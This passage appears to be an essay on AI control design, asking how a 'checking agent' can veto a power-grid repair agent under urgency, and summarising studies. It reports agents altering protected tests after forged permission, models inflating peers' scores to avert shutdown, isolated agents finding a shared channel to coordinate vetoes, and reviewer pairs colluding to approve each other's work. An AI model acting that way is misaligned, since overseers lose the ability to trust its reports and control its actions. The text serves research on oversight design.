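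Madison wanted officials to have both the means and a motive to resist. For the checking agent, this comes to four conditions:

- **Opposed goals:** its task is to keep bad commands off the grid, and it gains nothing when the repair agent finishes quickly.
- **Independent information:** it can find out the state of the grid without relying on the repair agent, and it doesn't make the same mistakes.
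- **Power to block:** no command reaches the equipment without its approval.
- **A reward for blocking:** its training or scoring gives credit for a justified refusal.

Power to block is the easiest of these to provide, because ordinary software can hold a command until an approval arrives. Deciding how wide that power should be is harder. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested two open-weight models (which anyone can download) as reviewers of another agent's decisions under two rules. One rule let the reviewer replace any decision. The other let it replace a decision only if a program verified its proof that the decision broke a fixed constraint and the replacement did not.

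In 96 policy tasks, the original decision was already the best option. With the broad power, each model replaced 85 of these decisions with worse ones, but under the evidence rule, both models kept all 96. The evidence rule also stopped reviewers from improving decisions that were permissible but mediocre. In a second set of tasks, about public projects, it lowered the share of such decisions that were changed to the best option by 51 percentage points for one model and 87.5 for the other.

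Besides causing delay, a careless checking agent with broad powers could turn a correct repair into a blackout. This is a reason to let the agent refuse commands on stated grounds but not issue its own commands.

### Speed and the cost of delay

Courts and legislatures often defer because they are slow, but AI checks are much faster. According to *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a check written as code takes microseconds and a judgement by a model takes seconds. Code can't settle everything, though. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three days, code can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. On the grid, code could confirm that the repair agent is allowed to operate a certain switch, but it couldn't determine whether operating it now is wise.

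The earlier rule for when to use a check, (1 − p)A > pD, shows how much speed matters. Here p is the probability that the grid is really failing, A is the loss from a bad command and D is the loss from delay. Suppose a bad command causes a loss of 200 and a blackout a loss of 1,000, and a failing grid is equally likely to black out at any moment in the next ten minutes. A ten-minute human review would come too late, so D is 1,000. A 30-second review by an AI agent takes a twentieth of that time, so it has a 5% chance of coming too late and D is 50.

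AI agents don't answer to voters, so penalties in training replace blame as the incentive. The last column assumes that training penalised needless delay four times as heavily as bad approvals.

| Type of review | D | Waive if p is above | Same, if training mostly penalised delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, ten minutes | 1,000 | 17% | 5% |
| AI agent, 30 seconds | 50 | 80% | 50% |
| Code, well under a second | Almost 0 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

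The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a checking agent can have a strong bias towards giving way and still insist on a fast check. However, even an unbiased agent will waive a 30-second review if the repair agent convinces it that p is 90%. And if the grid would fail in five seconds, only code could review the command in time.

The model's earlier limitation also applies here, since a repair agent can choose the wrong switch in a real emergency.

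### Whose information?

A checking agent that reads only the repair agent's report depends on that report as much as Congress depended on the Johnson administration's account of the Gulf of Tonkin incident. But engineers can connect the checking agent directly to the grid's sensors, which gives it an advantage over judges when a government withholds secret evidence from them.

Direct access helps less if both agents misread the sensors in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, especially when the models share a developer or architecture. The overlap is also greater between more accurate models, so the problem may grow as models improve.

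Suppose the repair agent misreads the situation in 10% of cases. If the checking agent independently misses 10% of those errors, a mistake gets past both agents in 1% of cases. If it shares 60% of the repair agent's errors, that rises to 6%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that nobody would notice such mistakes, because two models that agree raise no alarm, whether they are both right or both wrong.

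Adding more checking agents may not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, fewer than the best single model (90.5%), even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Some evidence from teams is more encouraging. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave agents real software bugs to fix, along with a protected test file that contradicted the correct fix, so no permitted change could pass the tests. In 42 episodes, teams of three agents shared a message board. When one agent posted a diagnosis, the others usually inspected the code themselves before acting on it.

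Teams combining GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised the contradiction in 19 of 21 episodes, while teams of three copies of Sol recognised it in 14 of 21. The samples are small and the instructions set no deadline, but the result still supports using a checking agent from a different developer. So does the finding that copies of one model behaved very similarly in the race game.

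### Pressure from peers and from claimed authority

Agents often abandon correct answers when other agents disagree. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) told 23 open-weight models that several peers all preferred a different, wrong answer. On average, the models gave up a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and on 71.0% of questions that asked them to recall a fact. If several repair agents all reported an imminent blackout, a checking agent might abandon its own correct reading of the sensors.

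The repair agent might also claim that a manager has approved the waiver. In Zhang's experiment, agents working alone received a forged message saying that a human had authorised them to change the protected test. Sol changed the test in two of seven episodes when it had convenient editing tools, and in none of seven when it had to write each change as a formal patch. Gemini, under different instructions, changed it in one of five episodes and then reversed the change, while Fable never changed it. No model changed the test after merely learning that another agent had done so without punishment.

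The strength of the claimed authority may not matter much. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) compared norms backed by anything from a casual remark to an executive's order, and found that eight models conformed 80–88% of the time at every level of authority. In Zhang's results, by contrast, a peer's example had no effect and a forged permission sometimes did. Zhang's agents had an explicit rule against changing the test, which may explain the difference. If so, that is a reason to tell the checking agent in advance that it may not accept a waiver from anyone in the conversation.

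### Loyalty to a shared side

Legislators often protect a president of their own party. AI models show a weaker form of this. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models by showing them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when nobody had a group label, 16.7% when the others belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another group. Even arbitrary labels such as Group Blue and Group Green had an effect.

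In a similar experiment on people, the corresponding figures were 32%, 58% and 8%. Asking the models to reason before answering cut conformity to 6.7% when there were no labels and removed most of the effect of the groups. When the models answered without reasoning, a right answer from one member of the other group raised a model's conformity to its own group to 21.4%.

More recent models can be loyal to colleagues when given a professional role. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, had nine models estimate figures in a company's accounts, such as a reserve for bad debts. The models then received a message disputing the estimate without evidence, sent by a senior partner in the audit firm, a colleague or the company's finance chief.

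When the finance chief wanted a lower figure, which would have made the company look more profitable, the models gave way in only two of 371 trials. The six models from OpenAI and Anthropic raised their estimate, which was the cautious choice, in 25% of trials when the partner asked for a higher one and in 19% when a colleague did, but in only 4% when a message just asked them to confirm it. They rarely lowered it for anyone. Two open-weight models usually lowered theirs for the partner, Gemma 4 31B in all 38 trials and Qwen3.8 27B in 43 of 48.

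All these requests came from humans, and auditing has explicit norms about clients that grid repair may lack. But the results suggest that a checking agent may resist more if its instructions describe the repair agent as the party under review rather than as a colleague.

Agents can also protect other AI agents without being told to. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a University of California study that placed seven models in scenarios where following an order would shut down another AI system. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some models raised the scores of poorly performing peers to keep them above the threshold for shutdown. If operators would switch off a repair agent for making errors, an agent checking its work might under-report those errors.

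Even agents that can veto one another may share a goal. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the evaluation group METR investigated. Ali recounts that METR found that agents meant to work in isolation had discovered a shared channel and adopted conventions for holds, vetoes and stops. Some risked failing their own tasks for joint projects. Their vetoes helped them coordinate, nearly the opposite of what Madison wanted vetoes to do.

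### Blame and rewards

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about blame. The researchers paired 800 copies of Llama-3.3-70B, each with an assigned attitude to risk, in a game where partners shared the gains and losses. After each round, each agent divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner. People playing this game had taken more credit for success than blame for failure, by 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap for agents was 0.031, and it did not predict how far they compromised once the researchers allowed for the distance between partners.

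AI agents therefore probably don't fear blame in the way people do. But cautious agents may still give way to bold ones. In the experiment, cautious agents moved further towards bold partners than bold agents moved towards them, whereas among people the bold partners moved further. This is weak evidence about a modern checking agent, because the experiment used only one, fairly old model.

Training to be helpful is a more likely cause of deference. Wang cites research showing that training on human preferences rewards agreement with the user. Wang also cites a benchmark in which an older model accepted false claims from an authority 80% of the time, while advanced models did so at most 11% of the time. Newer training has evidently reduced the problem, at least for questions with a known answer.

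Developers could also reward refusal directly. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, suggest borrowing methods that regulators use against price-fixing, such as rewards for whistleblowers and leniency for whoever confesses first. They warn that heavy penalties could discourage useful cooperation, and that a developer could clear an agent's bad record by releasing a slightly altered copy. For the grid, rewarding every refusal would be a mistake, since the checking agent could collect the reward by blocking sound repairs.

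### Waivers that outlast their cause

Agents that waive checks for each other may keep doing so after the reason has gone. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents verify each other's work. A rule required them to see the full record of the work before approving it, but the channel between them was too narrow to carry the record, so they were only allowed to reject. The agents earned points for correct verdicts, and approving usually earned more points than rejecting. Once a pair had twice broken the rule by approving each other's work, Cahyono saved the pair's history and replayed it under different conditions, for a total of 1,325 runs.

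| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty for each improper approval | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the breach | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures show how often both agents still approved each other's work. Without a reward, replacing one agent stopped mutual approval because the newcomer always refused to approve the other's work, but the remaining agent kept approving most of the newcomer's. When the reward continued, mutual approval often returned.

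Penalties worked better in a simulation that Idowu and colleagues cite, where collusion between pricing programs fell almost to zero as the penalty rose. Those programs learned directly from their payoffs, whereas Cahyono's agents only read about a lower score, which may be why most of them ignored it.

The most effective remedy besides erasing memory was making the rule possible to follow. Once the channel could carry full records, the agents approved deliberately faulty work in only two of 135 cases. This fits the evidence that single agents break rules mainly when they have no permitted way to do the task.

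Cahyono's agents were rewarded for approval and faced no emergency, so their behaviour doesn't prove that one waived review on the grid would lead to others. It does make that outcome plausible if waivers happen repeatedly and the checking agent remembers them. A practical rule would be to design a review short enough to complete in an emergency, so the agents never need to learn to do without it.

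### The nearest tests of urgency

*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) came closest to testing a checking agent under urgency. Its 600 scenarios draw on sources such as accident investigations and emergency management records. In each, a supervisor or counterpart makes a request, and the agent must comply, refuse or pass the decision to a higher authority. Every request had four versions: neutral, urgent, backed by authority and backed by social pressure. Eight models answered alone, then in groups where three specialists, one each for policy, hidden harm and oversight, advised a final agent.

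Alone, the models gave the same answer to all four versions in 83.9% of scenarios. In groups, this fell to 72.6%, so dividing the work made the decision more sensitive to the request's wording. Authority and social pressure were especially disruptive. However, the groups' main error was wrongly passing decisions upward, rather than giving way. They made this error in 28.3% of the relevant cases, compared with 3.8% for models working alone. One model, Mistral-Small-24B, followed a lone specialist's recommendation 69.8% of the time when it was to pass the decision upward, but only 0.2% of the time when it was to comply.

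Sheshanarayana and Magar point out that all their specialists looked for risks, so a different design might behave differently. The requests were also fixed text, so no requesting agent could argue back. Still, the result suggests that a group of checking agents could fail in a crisis by sending an urgent repair to a human who has no time to consider it.

Urgency has a different effect on agents that are trying to agree. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), two agents negotiating under a time limit closed more deals when every turn included a reminder to act with urgency, but no information about the time left, than when they were shown a countdown. But negotiators usually gain from a deal, and a checking agent whose goals oppose those of the agent it checks shouldn't.

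### Who may lift a freeze?

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a separation of powers for large groups of agents with different owners. Agents debate and vote on rules, which are written as programs on a public blockchain. Ordinary software carries out the work within those rules, and humans judge disputes and penalise the owners of agents that misbehave. A component called the Guardian compares each agent's behaviour with its usual pattern and automatically freezes anything too unusual.

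Because the freeze is automatic, the repair agent can't persuade anyone to defer to it in an emergency. But emergencies call for unusual behaviour, so the Guardian might freeze the agent just as it begins a necessary repair.

A human Override Panel with a quorum of at least five then decides whether to lift the freeze. Nobody with ties to a participating agent may sit on it. This separates the system that starts an automatic freeze from the people who end it, much as Rossiter would have wanted. But the panel can also order freezes itself, amend the basic rules and impose penalties, so it holds several powers that constitutions usually divide.

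In the power grid case, a panel of five people would have to meet and understand the problem within ten minutes. They would be frightened, short of information and aware that they could be blamed for a blackout, so the human reasons for deferring would return at this last stage. The panel would also depend on evidence from the system it oversees. Ruan and Zhang assume that they can trust the "clerk" agents that register participants, brief voters and turn decisions into code, and they leave checks on those agents to later work.

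Nobody yet knows whether AgentCity works. Ruan and Zhang planned an experiment with 200 agents but had not chosen its main model. The plan varies how many parts of the system are in place and how many agents take part, but not how urgent their work is.

### Defaults that stop or release an action

A system also needs a default for when nobody answers in time. Under *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for commerce between AI agents, an agent's request that breaks a policy goes to a human with an urgency label from low to critical. The request fails if nobody approves it within a set time, normally 30 minutes. A more urgent label can get the request seen sooner, but the request still needs approval. Ackerman's emergency powers also lapse without approval.

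The opposite default lets the action go ahead, as does the German rule that a state of defence can count as declared without a vote. For software, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends an emergency bypass that someone has to open deliberately. The bypass should have a named owner, a stated reason, a limited scope, a record of the evidence available at the time and a required follow-up.

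With the costs assumed earlier and no reviewer available, stopping the repair costs 1,000p on average and releasing it costs 200(1 − p), so releasing it is better when p is above 17%. That threshold is low enough for a repair agent to exceed easily by exaggerating, so the estimate of p should come from the sensors, not from the agent requesting the release.

The default could also depend on the command. If nobody answers, a change that operators can reverse within a minute might go through, while one that could destroy a transformer would wait. After a release, humans should keep the full record for the follow-up, but the checking agent probably shouldn't. In Cahyono's experiment, agents usually kept approving each other's work when only part of their memory was erased, so operators would do better to start the next shift with a fresh checking agent.
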